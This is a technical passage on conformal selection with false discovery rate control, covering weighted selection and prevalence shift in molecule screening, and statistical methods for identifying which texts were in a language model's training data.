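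Suppose half of a library belongs to family A and half to family B, and chemists have tested 80% of A but only 20% of B. Family A makes up 80% of the calibration set and 20% of the untested molecules. A calibration molecule from A therefore has a weight of 20/80, or 0.25, and one from B has a weight of 80/20, or 4.

Jin and Candès replace the counts in the conformal p-value with sums of weights. For the clipped form, and leaving ties aside, the weighted p-value of a candidate is

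p(weighted) = (w + total weight of the calibration nulls that score higher) / (w + total weight of the calibration set),

where w is the candidate's own weight. If all weights are equal, this is the ordinary clipped p-value.

In the example, 80 of the 100 calibration molecules come from family A, with weight 0.25 each, and 20 come from family B, with weight 4 each, so the total weight is 80 × 0.25 + 20 × 4 = 100. If two calibration nulls outscore a candidate from family B, the candidate's unweighted p-value is 3/101, or 3.0%. Its weighted p-value is 4.5/104, or 4.3%, if both nulls come from A, and 12/104, or 11.5%, if both come from B. Nulls from B count more against the candidate because most of the pool comes from B.

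Weighting reduces power where chemists have tested least. A candidate from B that outscores every calibration null has a p-value of 4/104, or 3.8%, compared with a minimum of 1.0% without weighting.

### Why BH needs a repair

A weighted p-value is valid for a single candidate, but weighting can break the positive dependence among p-values that BH relies on. The total weight of the calibration set varies by chance, and this can push two p-values in opposite directions.

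For example, suppose a calibration set has 90 molecules with weight 1 and may also contain nulls of a rarely tested kind, each with weight 10 and a score of 0.8. Two candidates each have weight 1. The first scores 0.9, with four ordinary nulls above it, and the second scores 0.7, with five above it. Without rare nulls, their p-values are 5/91 (5.5%) and 6/91 (6.6%). With two rare nulls, the first p-value falls to 5/111 (4.5%), because the rare nulls add only to the denominator. The second rises to 26/111 (23.4%), because they outscore that candidate and so add to the numerator too.

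Jin and Candès proved that positive dependence can fail in this way. They also proved that BH stays within its limit as the calibration set grows, provided the weights are bounded, and it stayed within the limit in all their experiments. *Almost Controlled* (Lim, 2026) later showed that BH can exceed the limit with a calibration set of ordinary size, which had been an open question. In one of the paper's constructed cases, with 80 calibration examples, eight candidates and a 10% limit, the FDR is 11.4%.

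That case needs extreme weights, with the largest 137 times the smallest. Lim shows that, with n calibration examples and m candidates, the worst relative excess of the FDR over q is of order √(Bm/(nq)), where B is the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. A computer search over hundreds of unfavourable cases found relative excesses of at most 0.17 times that quantity when B was no more than a tenth of n. With 10,000 calibration examples, 100 candidates, B = 10 and q = 10%, this rule of thumb gives an FDR of at most 11.7%. The rule is unproven. The proven bound is about ten times looser, and requires about 380,000 calibration examples to guarantee a relative excess below 30% with the same B, m and q.

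Jin and Candès had already proposed a procedure with an exact guarantee, weighted conformalized selection. It gives each candidate its own threshold.

1. Treat the candidate as one more calibration example, with the cutoff c in place of its unknown outcome, and compute p-values for all the other candidates on that basis. These are auxiliary p-values, which serve only to set the threshold.
2. Set the candidate's own p-value to zero and run BH on the whole collection. If the resulting list has k members, the candidate passes when its actual weighted p-value is at most qk/m.
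3. Prune the candidates that pass. Multiply each one's k by a random number between zero and one, and find the largest r for which at least r of these products are no greater than r. Keep the candidates with those products.

The auxiliary p-values remove the dependence by treating the candidate and the calibration examples as one group, so k is the same whichever member is the candidate. (As in the unweighted proof, this step replaces the cutoff with a null's true outcome, which does not change k.) Within the group, each member's chance of being the candidate is proportional to its weight, which makes the weighted rank uniform. A null therefore passes with probability at most qk/m, and if it then counts as 1/k of a list, the FDR stays within q, as in ordinary BH.

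Pruning is necessary because k can differ from one candidate to the next. A null may pass based on a list of 50, but if the final list has only 20 candidates, it adds 1/20 to the false discovery proportion. The random number keeps it with a probability of about 20/50, which reduces its expected contribution to 1/50. Jin and Candès also tried pruning without random numbers, but that version selected nothing in simulations with 250 calibration examples and 100 candidates.

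### Weighted selection on drug data

Jin and Candès tested the procedure on the HIV dataset from their earlier work, this time training the neural network on 40% of the molecules. To imitate chemists who assay promising molecules first, they put each remaining molecule into the calibration set with a probability that rose with the network's prediction. They treated the weights as known because they had set the probabilities themselves.

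Over 200 runs with limits of 10%, 20% and 50%, both the new procedure and plain BH with weighted p-values kept the FDR within the limit, apart from random fluctuation. Both did so again in a second experiment, which selected from 5,000 drug–protein pairs. In that experiment, as in the unweighted one, the clipped form found the largest number of strong binders.

The HIV experiment was an easy case. If the network's predictions are probabilities, the formula makes a molecule with a prediction near 1 only about one and a half times as likely to enter the calibration set as one with a prediction near 0. Jin and Candès also did not run the unweighted method on these data, so we can't tell how much the weights helped.

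Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power*, made that comparison in simulations, and the unweighted methods exceeded a 10% FDR limit under covariate shift. Their own method doesn't use p-values. It estimates each candidate's odds of being a null, then chooses the loosest cut-off on those odds that keeps the weighted share of nulls among passing calibration examples within the limit. This Neyman–Pearson approach, named after a classical theorem on the most powerful test, guarantees FDR control only in large samples.

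In a simulation without any shift, the Neyman–Pearson method found 70% to 74% of the targets using a model that matched how the data were generated, while conformal selection found 40% to 43% using a misspecified linear model. When both methods used the linear model, they performed about equally, so most of the gain probably came from the better model.

### What the weights require

A laboratory rarely has a formula for its chemists' preferences, so it has to estimate the weights. This requires no new assays, because the weights depend only on the molecules' features. The laboratory can train a classifier to tell tested molecules from untested ones, then convert the classifier's probabilities into weights.

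Errors in the weights loosen the guarantee. Let γ be the largest factor by which any estimated weight differs from the true one, in either direction. For a large pool, Jin and Candès bound the FDR of weighted conformalized selection by about γ² × q. If every weight is within a factor of 1.2, a 10% limit becomes 14.4%, and with a factor of two it becomes 40%. Since γ is the worst case over all kinds of molecule, bad estimates for one kind can make the bound useless, even if the actual FDR is much lower than the bound.

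Estimated weights have worked better in experiments than this bound suggests. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) reports simulations in which a related selection method stayed within its error limits under three covariate shifts. *ConfHit* (2026), which deals with molecules designed by generative models, includes a scaffold test in two design tasks. The p-values of nulls were far from uniform without weights, but estimated weights made them nearly uniform.

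The ConfHit test used only scaffolds that also appeared in the test set, and weighting requires this kind of overlap. If chemists have never assayed a molecule from family B, no calibration molecule can represent the B molecules in the pool, whatever its weight. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) limits the weighted approach to overlapping distributions. In the lipophilicity test, no scaffold in the test pool occurred among the familiar molecules, so weights based on scaffolds would have failed, though weights based on broader features might have worked. Srivastava and Kassetty call weighted selection a natural remedy but did not test it.

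Weighting also assumes that the link between structure and activity is the same for tested and untested molecules. This holds if the chemists chose which molecules to test using only the recorded features, but not if they also relied on something else, such as unpublished results for similar compounds. The tested molecules would then be active more often than untested ones with the same recorded features, and no weight based on those features could correct for the difference. A change in the assay would cause the same problem.

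### When failures become more common

The share of nulls can also change by itself. Choi analyses this prevalence shift, assuming that nulls have the same score distribution in the calibration data and the test pool. Let s be the share of nulls in the source of the calibration data and r their share in the test pool.

With a large calibration set, the clipped form amounts to running BH with null-reference p-values at level q/s. The FDR of that procedure is at most the level times the share of nulls in the pool, which gives r × q/s. Because the level cannot exceed one, the worst-case FDR in large samples is

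r × min(1, q/s).

Suppose the target FDR, q, is 10%, and nulls make up 20% of the source and 80% of the pool. BH then in effect runs at a level of 50%, and the FDR can reach 40%. If the share of nulls in the source is below q, the level rises to 100% and the method selects the whole pool. The clipped form keeps the FDR at or below q if nulls are at least as common in the source as in the pool, or if their share in the pool is no more than q.

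Choi proves that some scores come arbitrarily close to the worst case. Suppose a score marks every target and 16% of the nulls as promising. In a pool of 1,000 molecules with 80% nulls, it marks 200 targets and 128 nulls, so 39% of the marked molecules are nulls. Only 20% of the calibration molecules are nulls, so marked nulls make up 16% of 20%, or 3.2%, of the calibration data. This gives each marked candidate a clipped p-value of about 3.2%. BH accepts 328 candidates out of 1,000 if their p-values are at most 3.28%, so it selects all the marked molecules.

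In one of AstraZeneca's project assays, Friesacher and colleagues counted 82% of 10,465 compounds as active enough, so 18% were nulls. If a company calibrated on these data with a 10% FDR limit and screened a pool with 95% nulls, the worst-case FDR would be 53%. Within a project, the risk arises when successes become rarer over time, as they did in two of the assays.

### Long lists or none

Null-reference p-values remove this problem, because they do not depend on s. Their weakness is that they need many calibration nulls, which an enriched source does not have. With K calibration nulls, no p-value can be below 1/(K + 1), so any list that is not empty must contain at least

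m / (q(K + 1))

candidates, rounded up. A source of about 1,000 molecules with 20% nulls supplies roughly 199 of them. For a pool of 2,000 at q = 10%, the method then selects at least 100 molecules or none.

If that pool contains only 40 targets, at least 60% of any list is wrong, so the method can return a list in at most 16% of runs without exceeding the FDR limit. Power is then at most 16% too, even if the model ranks every target above every null. Choi calculates that if 1% of a very large pool are targets, power can approach 100% at this FDR limit only with at least 900 calibration nulls.

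### How a few misleading molecules can ruin a list

The null-reference form still requires old and new nulls to have the same distribution of scores, and a very small difference can break the guarantee. Choi constructs a case with 999 calibration nulls and a pool of 2,000 molecules, 80% of them nulls. At q = 10%, the minimum list is 20 molecules. In this case, 1.5% of the nulls in the pool score higher than every calibration null, and all the targets score lower than every null.

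On average, the pool contains 24 of these misleading nulls, each with a p-value of 1/1,000. BH accepts 20 candidates if their p-values are all at most 0.10 × 20/2,000 = 1/1,000, so 20 misleading nulls are enough to produce a list with no targets. The pool contains at least 20 of them in 82% of draws, so the FDR is at least 82%, even though 98.5% of the nulls behave exactly like the calibration nulls.

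This failure happens more easily with a larger calibration set. With 199 calibration nulls, the shortest non-empty list would contain 100 molecules, so 24 misleading molecules could not fill it by themselves. With 999, BH relies on much smaller p-values, which depend on the extreme tail of the scores, where a slight difference between old and new nulls matters most.

The case is extreme because the model ranks every target last. If all 400 targets outscored the calibration nulls instead, BH would select about 460 molecules, of which roughly 60 (13%) would be nulls. Without the misleading nulls, that share would be 8%. Misleading nulls raise the share most when few targets in the pool score highly.

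Molecules that are not targets can look like targets for chemical reasons. Molecules with very similar structures can have very different properties, which chemists call an activity cliff, and a new series may resemble known successes without sharing their activity. In the lipophilicity test, Srivastava and Kassetty examined the 5% of test molecules with the highest predictions. Of those that least resembled the training data, 58% were targets, compared with 73% of the others.

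### Labelling a random sample of the pool

The most direct remedy is to assay a random sample of the new pool, which Choi calls a pilot sample, and calibrate on it. The sample is exchangeable with the rest of the pool, so ordinary clipped p-values computed from it keep the FDR within the limit, no matter how unrepresentative the older data are. The older data can still be used to train the model. The 428 molecules with new scaffolds in the lipophilicity test were in effect a pilot sample.

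Choi compared the options on AqSolDB, a database of molecules with measured solubility in water. Molecules with a solubility of at least 0.1 moles per litre were targets, and the rest were nulls. A random forest trained on 2,994 of the 9,980 molecules produced the scores. Each of 1,000 runs used 999 source molecules with 20% nulls on average and a pool of 2,000 molecules with 80% nulls.

In one version, the source nulls were a fair sample of all nulls. In a second, the source nulls were more likely to include oily molecules, and in a third, less likely. Oily molecules tend to dissolve poorly, so a good model gives them low scores. The table shows FDR and power in percent, with the FDR limit at q = 10%.

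| Calibration | Fair source nulls: FDR / power | Too many oily nulls: FDR / power | Too few oily nulls: FDR / power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, clipped | 38.95 / 71.87 | 61.85 / 93.64 | 10.53 / 22.33 |
| Source, null-reference | 4.02 / 8.04 | 20.61 / 40.46 | 0.03 / 0.06 |
| Pilot of 100 labels | 3.40 / 6.92 | 3.43 / 7.05 | 3.91 / 8.60 |
| Pilot of 500 labels | 7.70 / 14.74 | 7.28 / 13.93 | 7.66 / 16.09 |
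| Source nulls plus pilot of 100 | 7.84 / 15.64 | 17.68 / 35.21 | 1.88 / 3.84 |
| Source nulls plus pilot of 500 | 8.46 / 16.09 | 11.56 / 22.60 | 3.97 / 7.75 |

With fair source nulls, the clipped form had an FDR of 38.95%, close to the theoretical worst case of 40%. The null-reference form stayed within its FDR limit there, but its FDR reached twice the limit when the source contained too many oily nulls, because real failures in the pool then outscored them too easily. When the source contained too few, it selected almost nothing. The high power figures in the second column come from exceeding the limit, so they don't show that those methods are better.

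Both pilots stayed within the limit in every version but found few targets. With 100 labels, the smallest clipped p-value is 1/101, so any list must have at least 199 molecules. With 500 labels, a list must have at least 40.

Adding the source nulls to the pilot nulls gives finer p-values. With 100 pilot labels, this raised the power from 6.92% to 15.64% when the source nulls were fair, but it raised the FDR to 17.68% when the source had too many oily nulls. Choi derives a stricter BH level that restores the FDR limit for any source, but the corrected method selects only molecules that the pilot alone would have selected. Source nulls are therefore useful only if a laboratory has reason to believe they resemble the new nulls, and a small pilot can hardly provide that reason.

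A pilot also requires many assays relative to the number of soluble molecules it helps find. In this experiment, 500 random assays would find about 100 soluble molecules, while the selection that follows finds about 56 of the 400 soluble molecules in the pool. Using the same pilot to screen a much larger pool would find more soluble molecules per pilot assay, but the minimum list size grows in proportion to the pool.

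The laboratory must draw the pilot at random and fix its size in advance. Choi notes that the proof does not cover a laboratory that picks pilot molecules for their structure, stops when it has seen enough successes, or uses the pilot to improve the model. It also does not cover one that runs several of these procedures and keeps the longest list.

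## How is it used to identify a model's training data?

Companies seldom publish the texts and images they use to train their models. A publisher may want to know which of its books were used to train a model, and a researcher may want to know which benchmark questions were in the training data. Both start with a list of candidates and want a subset that consists mostly of training data. Researchers call the candidates that were used in training "members" and the rest "non-members".

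In *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) treat the task as conformal selection, with members as the targets and non-members as the nulls. They call the FDR the false identification rate. They have lawsuits in mind, such as one in which the film company Strike 3 accuses Meta of infringing its copyright in at least 2,396 films, with potential damages of more than $350 million.

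The older approach, membership inference, decides separately whether each candidate is a member of the training data. Studies usually report how many members a detector finds when it wrongly flags only a small share of non-members. Liu and colleagues give an example where even a small share makes most of the flagged candidates wrong. A list of one million candidates contains 1,000 members, and a detector flags 80% of the members and 0.1% of the non-members. That is 800 members and 999 non-members, so 55.5% of the candidates it flags are not in the training data.

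A proper test of a single text would compare the model with many similar models trained without that text, which would take far too much computation for a large model. Liu and colleagues instead keep the model fixed and compare the text with texts that the model has not seen. As in other uses of conformal selection, the error limit then applies only to the list as a whole.

### Detection scores

A language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. Training raises these probabilities for the training texts, which lowers their perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. An unusually low perplexity suggests that a text was in the training data.

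Some texts, such as a table of numbers or a standard legal notice, are easy to predict even if the model has never seen them. The zlib ratio allows for this by dividing a perplexity measure by the text's size after compression with the program zlib. Repetitive text compresses to a small size, so dividing by that size offsets the text's low perplexity.

In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) proposed Min-K%, which averages the log probabilities of the K% of tokens in a text that the model gives the lowest probabilities. K = 20 worked best in their tests. An unseen text often contains a few words that the model gives a low probability, such as an unfamiliar name, while a text from the training data is less likely to. A high average therefore suggests that the text was in the training data. Liu and colleagues follow the opposite convention,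 so a low value of any score they use suggests membership.

Suppose a text has ten tokens. The model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of eight tokens and 0.01 to each of the other two, which are rare names. If training on the text raises the probability of each name to 0.1, the average negative log probability falls by about a third over all ten tokens, from 1.48 to 1.02, and by half over the two names, from 4.6 to 2.3.

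All these scores separate members from non-members poorly. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a random member looks more like training data than a random non-member does, so guessing would give 50%. On WikiMIA, a dataset of Wikipedia pages about events, Shi and colleagues measured an average AUC of 72% for Min-K% and 67% for perplexity. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports lower averages for Min-K%, between 56% and 62% depending on text length.

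According to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), Min-K%, a newer score, tends to flag unseen texts as training data when they consist of common words. A later version, Min-K%++, normalises the token probabilities, but it needs the model's probability for every token in the vocabulary, which closed models do not provide.

Shi and colleagues also used Min-K% to look for copyrighted books in GPT-3's training data. They chose the threshold that best separated excerpts from 50 books known to be memorised by ChatGPT from excerpts from 50 books first published in 2023. They then applied it to 100 excerpts from each of 100 copyrighted books. For nearly 90% of the books, it flagged more than half of the excerpts as training data. Conformal selection adds a limit, missing from this procedure, on the share of flagged excerpts that were not in the training data.

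### From scores to a list

The calibration set contains only known non-members, such as news articles published after the model's training ended or documents that have never been public. Their scores must be comparable with those of the non-members in the pool. Liu and colleagues' method, Provable Training Data Identification (PTDI), has five steps.

1. Compute a detection score for every calibration text and every candidate.
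2. Give each candidate a null-reference p-value, counting the calibration texts that score at least as low.
3. Estimate the share of non-members in the pool.
4. Multiply every p-value by this estimate.
5. Apply BH at level q.

Steps 3 and 4 account for the share of nulls, as the clipped p-value does in other applications. Clipped p-values take that share from the calibration set, but here every calibration text is a null. The two forms of the p-value are therefore identical, and neither contains any information about the make-up of the pool, so the share of nulls has to be estimated from the pool itself.

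Suppose the estimated share of non-members in the pool is one half. Every p-value is then halved, so a candidate with a p-value of 0.03 enters BH with 0.015. Since p/2 ≤ qk/m exactly when p ≤ 2qk/m, the method selects the same candidates as BH at level 2q, which is 20% when q = 10%. If half of the pool really are non-members, the FDR is at most about 20% × 0.5, or 10%. If 80% are non-members and the estimate is still one half, the bound rises to 16%.

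### Reading the share of members from the p-values

The p-values of non-members spread evenly between zero and one, while those of members should cluster near zero. Almost all the p-values near one therefore belong to non-members, and counting them gives an estimate of how many non-members there are. About a tenth of non-members should have p-values above 0.9, so if 50 of 1,000 candidates have p-values that high, there are probably about 500 non-members.

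In terms of densities, let π be the share of members and f the density of their p-values. The density of all the p-values at the upper end is

(1 − π) × 1 + π × f(1).

If f(1) is zero, this equals the share of non-members. If some members have p-values near one, the estimate is too high, which reduces power but does not inflate the FDR.

The standard method, Storey's estimator, counts the p-values above a cut-off, usually 0.5, and divides by the number expected if every candidate were a non-member. Some members have p-values above 0.5, so the estimated share of non-members is usually too high. A higher cut-off would include fewer members but leave fewer p-values to count, which makes the estimate less stable.

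Liu and colleagues replace the cut-off with a smooth weight, called a Beta kernel, that rises towards one. A p-value p gets the weight

(1/b + 1) × p^(1/b),

where the bandwidth b sets how quickly the weight falls away from one. With b = 0.1, a p-value of 1 gets a weight of 11, a p-value of 0.9 gets 3.8 and a p-value of 0.5 gets 0.01. The estimate is the average weight over the pool. Evenly spread p-values have an average weight of exactly one, so a pool with no members gives an estimate of about 100%.

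The kernel still gives weight to values slightly below one, where there are more members, so some bias remains. For small b, this bias is roughly proportional to the bandwidth b, so doubling b roughly doubles the bias. Taking twice the estimate at b and subtracting the estimate at 2b therefore cancels most of it. More generally, if the second bandwidth is γb, the estimate at b has weight γ/(γ − 1) and the estimate at γb has weight −1/(γ − 1). Statisticians call this kind of correction a jackknife.

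The table shows the effect in a simple case where half the pool are non-members and the density of the members' p-values falls linearly from 2 at p = 0 to 0 at p = 1.

| Estimator | Expected estimate of the non-member share | Resulting BH level for q = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Storey, cut-off 0.5 | 75.0% | 13.3% |
| Beta kernel, b = 0.2 | 64.3% | 15.6% |
| Beta kernel, b = 0.1 | 58.3% | 17.1% |
| Both kernels combined | 52.4% | 19.1% |
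| True share | 50.0% | 20.0% |

The correction makes the estimate less stable. By Liu and colleagues' variance formula, combining these two kernels gives nearly twice the variance of the kernel with b = 0.1 alone. Their rule for choosing γ tries several values on random subsamples and keeps the one with the lowest sum of the average estimate and its standard deviation. This favours stable estimates, but it also favours low estimates of the non-member share, which produce longer lists and, when too low, can push the FDR above its target.

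Liu and colleagues tested the estimator on passages from research papers with GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters. With perplexity as the score and members making up half of the pool, the typical error was about eight percentage points. An estimate of 42% instead of 50% raises the BH level from 20% to 23.8%, and the bound on the FDR from 10% to about 11.9%. With the zlib ratio and a pool of 90% members, the average estimate was off by 21 points. It was presumably too high, because a weak score leaves many members with p-values near one.

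An auditor who also has some confirmed members can estimate the share of non-members in the pool from average scores. If known members average 10, known non-members 20 and the pool 14, then about 40% of the pool are non-members. This version found more members in Liu and colleagues' tests on WikiMIA. It requires the known members to resemble the members in the pool.

### Two guarantees of different strength

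Without the scaling step, the method is the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure applied to null-reference p-values, so the usual false discovery rate guarantee holds at any sample size if the calibration texts are exchangeable with the non-members in the pool.

The theorem for the scaled version is weaker. It guarantees an FDR of at most q only in the limit as the pool grows, so it doesn't rule out a higher FDR in any finite pool. Liu and colleagues nonetheless call the control "strict" throughout.

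The method divides by the estimated share of non-members, so random error in the estimate does not average out. Suppose the true share is 50% and the estimate is 40% half the time and 60% the other half. The estimate is correct on average, but with q = 10%, the BH level is either 25% or 16.7%, which averages 20.8% instead of 20%. Liu and colleagues make the same point about their estimator for confirmed members and subtract a correction there, but they do not correct for it in the main method.

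The proof also assumes that the p-values are independent draws from a smooth density. Conformal p-values are dependent, because they share a calibration set, and discrete, because each is a multiple of 1/(n + 1). The estimate can therefore converge to the right value only if the calibration set grows with the pool, a condition that the theorem does not state.

BH can use an estimate of the share of nulls and still keep the FDR within q at any sample size, even with conformal p-values. This holds for a slightly cautious form of Storey's estimator, which adds one to the count of large p-values. Gao and Roquain (2026) restate this known result in *On min-Storey estimators for multiple testing and conformal novelty detection*, and *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (2022) contains a proof.

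Gao and Roquain also reduce the loss of power. They take the smallest of Storey's estimates over many cut-offs and multiply it by a factor slightly above one to correct for picking the smallest. In a simulation with 1,000 calibration examples and 1,000 candidates, plain BH selected 99.7 candidates on average, the best ordinary Storey estimator 106.8 and the new estimator 107.6. A second version, which searches over intervals, selected 112.6. Both new versions keep the finite-sample guarantee, which suits a court case better than a guarantee that holds only in the limit of infinitely large pools. Liu and colleagues did not compare their method with either new version.

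### A detector that uses paraphrases

*A Statistical Approach for Controlled Training Data Detection* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that limits the FDR without any known non-members. The method compares each text with paraphrases of itself, which serve as "knockoffs" (in statistics, artificial copies used as a control group).

A separate model writes ten paraphrases of each candidate text. For the original and each paraphrase, the detector computes the size of the gradient, which measures how much training on that text would change the tested model's parameters. The gradient should be smaller for a text the model has already trained on. The detector therefore subtracts the original's gradient size from the average for the paraphrases, and a large positive difference W suggests that the original was in the training data.

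For a non-member, the original and its paraphrases should be interchangeable, so W should be as likely to be 5 as −5. The number of texts with large negative values then shows roughly how many non-members have large positive values. The detector uses the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of texts with W ≤ −t) / (number of texts with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

If 100 texts have a W of at least 5 and nine have a W of −5 or less, the ratio is 10/100. At q = 10%, the detector can select all 100.

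This reasoning fails if a machine's paraphrases differ systematically from human writing, because W is then asymmetric even for non-members. On WikiMIA, with the FDR limit set at 10%, Hu and colleagues reported an FDR of 19.7% for GPT-2, 23.0% for Pythia-1.4B and 19.3% for GPT-Neo. On BBC articles, it was between 6.7% and 10.1%. They attribute the excess to imperfect paraphrases. When they kept only non-members whose values of W were nearly symmetric, the detector stayed within its limits, but an auditor could not apply this filter without already knowing which texts are non-members.

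Averaging over ten paraphrases can also break the symmetry, even if the paraphrases are perfect. Suppose the gradient size of any version of a text is 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1. The average over many paraphrases is about 1, so W is about +1 for 90% of non-members and about −9 for the rest. Hu and colleagues' proof of symmetry doesn't account for all ten comparisons sharing the same original. In their experiments, though, using more paraphrases reduced the FDR.

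The detector needs access to the model's gradients, which rules out most commercial models. PTDI can work with token probabilities alone.

### Error rates in the experiments

Liu and colleagues used four text datasets and two image datasets. In WikiMIA, pages created before 2017 are members and pages about events after the start of 2023 are non-members. ArXivTection contains passages from research papers, XSum summaries of BBC news articles, and BBC Real Time the articles themselves. In each of 1,000 runs, they randomly split a dataset in half, then used the non-members from one half as the calibration set and all of the other half as the test pool.

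| Dataset | Calibration non-members | Members in the pool | Non-members in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 398 | 460 | 398 |
| ArXivTection | 393 | 381 | 393 |
| XSum | 2,875 | 2,790 | 2,875 |
| BBC Real Time | 1,674 | 1,638 | 1,674 |
| VL-MIA/Flickr (images) | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| VL-MIA/DALL-E (images) | 148 | 148 | 148 |

As in the drug-discovery tests, the random split guarantees that plain BH stays within its limit on average, but errors in the estimated share could push the scaled version over the limit. Liu and colleagues tested for this and report that the scaled version stayed within the limit for every score they tried.

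For images, they used a score based on how uncertain a vision-language model is about each next token as it processes and describes the image. The FDR stayed within the limit for MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, and for MiniGPT-4 they also varied the share of members in the pool. On ArXivTection, the FDR stayed within the limit even when the calibration set was a tenth the size of the pool, although the share of errors then varied more from run to run.

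PTDI was compared with Hu and colleagues' knockoff-based detector in that detector's setting, using the same gradient statistic as the score. On WikiMIA with Pythia-1.4B and an FDR limit of 5%, the FDR was 4.94% for PTDI and 13.11% for the knockoff-based detector. Both methods ranked the texts by the same statistic, so the difference comes from how they set the threshold. PTDI had 398 real non-members to compare with, while the other detector had only paraphrases. The result therefore shows that real non-members are useful when an auditor has them.

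In this setting, Hu and colleagues had also fine-tuned the models on the members for three passes, or ten for GPT-2. Such recent, repeated training leaves strong traces, and their detector found 87% to 99.8% of the members on WikiMIA at a 10% limit. During pretraining, by contrast, a model may see a text only once among trillions of tokens.

*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) describes a different method. Its FDR was "mostly bounded" by the target in tests that included CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images.

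### How few members it finds

The method finds very few members of pretraining data at strict limits. The table compares its power (in percent) with that of plain BH and BH with Storey's estimator on WikiMIA with GPT-NeoX-20B.

| Limit q | Score | Plain BH | Storey | PTDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Perplexity | 0.46 | 1.07 | 1.65 |
| 10% | Min-K% | 1.69 | 3.54 | 5.90 |
| 20% | Perplexity | 2.37 | 6.00 | 10.88 |
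| 20% | Min-K% | 7.69 | 19.65 | 28.67 |
| 30% | Perplexity | 6.77 | 18.75 | 30.61 |
| 30% | Min-K% | 20.79 | 42.81 | 53.31 |

At the 10% limit, PTDI finds on average about eight of the 460 members with perplexity and 27 with Min-K%. Liu and colleagues describe the rise in power from 0.46% to 1.65% as a relative gain of 258%. Their text attributes this gain to Min-K%, but their table lists it under perplexity. The best power at this limit was 3.76% with LLaMA-7B and 2.49% with Pythia-6.9B.

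A small average can also mean that most runs select nothing. With 398 calibration texts and a 10% limit, plain BH must select either at least 22 of the 858 candidates or none. With perplexity, it found about two members per run on average, so more than four runs in five must have selected nothing. Scaling by an accurate estimate lowers the minimum number of selections to ten.

The low power follows from the weak scores. For a list to be 90% correct in this pool, a member must be nearly eight times as likely as a non-member to pass the threshold. Shi and colleagues measured an AUC of 70% for perplexity with GPT-NeoX-20B on their version of WikiMIA. If the scores of members and non-members followed bell curves of equal width with that AUC, only about 2% of members would pass such a threshold. A better estimate of the non-member share could therefore add little power at this limit, and a substantial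 gain would need a better score.

Liu and colleagues highlight a much larger gain, from 51.77% to 86.18%, for the same model with Min-K%. They obtained it with a limit of 50%, which allows half of the list to be wrong. Only 46% of this pool are non-members, so listing every candidate would satisfy the limit and give a power of 100%. PTDI selects the whole pool whenever it estimates that the non-member share is 50% or less. The 86% figure is therefore not evidence that the method can tell members from non-members.

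### Finding texts the model has not seen

Testing a model fairly requires benchmark questions that were not in its training data, and the same approach can be reversed to find them. *Controllable Contamination Detection for Reliable LLM Evaluation with Statistical Guarantees* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats unseen texts as the targets and members of the training data as the nulls. The FDR is then the expected share of retained questions that were in the training data, and the calibration set must consist of known members.

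Their method, FTD, combines several detection scores, including perplexity, Min-K% and Min-K%++. It computes a p-value from each score, converts it to

tan((0.5 − p) × π),

where π is here the ordinary circle constant, takes a weighted average and converts the result back into a single p-value. Very small p-values turn into very large numbers, so one score with strong evidence can dominate. With two equally weighted scores and p-values of 0.01 and 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.02. Scores that select more texts when BH uses them alone get more weight. The weights depend on the same data as the p-values, and the argument for FDR control again relies on a large pool.

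In tests on WikiMIA, ArXivTection and BBC Real Time with three models, the FDR was at most 10.1%, against a threshold of 15%. Power ranged from 51% to 100%. On WikiMIA it was at least 96%, far higher than in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Perplexity alone classified 91% of the WikiMIA texts correctly with Pythia-2.8B, although Shi and colleagues had measured an AUC of only 61% for the same score and model. The models had presumably been fine-tuned on the members, as in Hu and colleagues' setting.

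Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the filter restores a fair ranking of models. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on half of SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and compared the rankings of eight models before and after this contamination. The rank correlation was 0.50 on the full set and 1.00 on the questions that FTD kept. When they fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B on half of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, filtering raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.94.

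## Can one find texts outside the training data that make a fair comparison?

An auditor usually takes the calibration texts from private files or from material written after the training cutoff, the date when the developer stopped collecting data. The disputed texts are mostly older and public. A newspaper that sues over its archive, for example, wants to know about articles that have been online for years.

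Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a large difference between calibration and test data may invalidate their guarantee. A difference in the texts' age can be enough. A model trained on data up to 2022 has processed thousands of reports on the 2016 US election, so it gives high probabilities to the names and phrases in another such report, even one outside its training data. An article from 2024 mentions people and events that the training data could not contain. The older article therefore tends to have a lower perplexity, which the detector counts as evidence of membership.

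### Why the benchmark could not reveal the problem

All the non-members in WikiMIA are pages about events after the start of 2023. Liu and colleagues split the dataset at random, so the calibration texts and the pool's non-members come from the same set of recent pages and are exchangeable by construction.

Every old page in WikiMIA is a member, so a score that measured only a page's age would make no errors on this benchmark. A real dispute over pages from before 2017 would also involve old pages that the developer had left out, and the same score would select those as readily as the pages the developer had used.

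The error rates in these experiments therefore apply to pools whose non-members are as recent as the calibration texts. The age of the members may also have raised the measured power, since they could have low perplexity partly because they are old.

### Ten false members

Suppose a publisher submits 1,000 old articles, none of which the developer used. The auditor calibrates on 999 recent articles, with perplexity as the score and q = 0.10. Ten of the old articles have a lower perplexity than every recent one, so each has the smallest possible p-value, 1/1,000. BH accepts ten candidates if their p-values are at most 0.10 × 10/1,000, which is also 1/1,000. If no other article has a p-value low enough to be accepted, BH wrongly lists those ten as training data.

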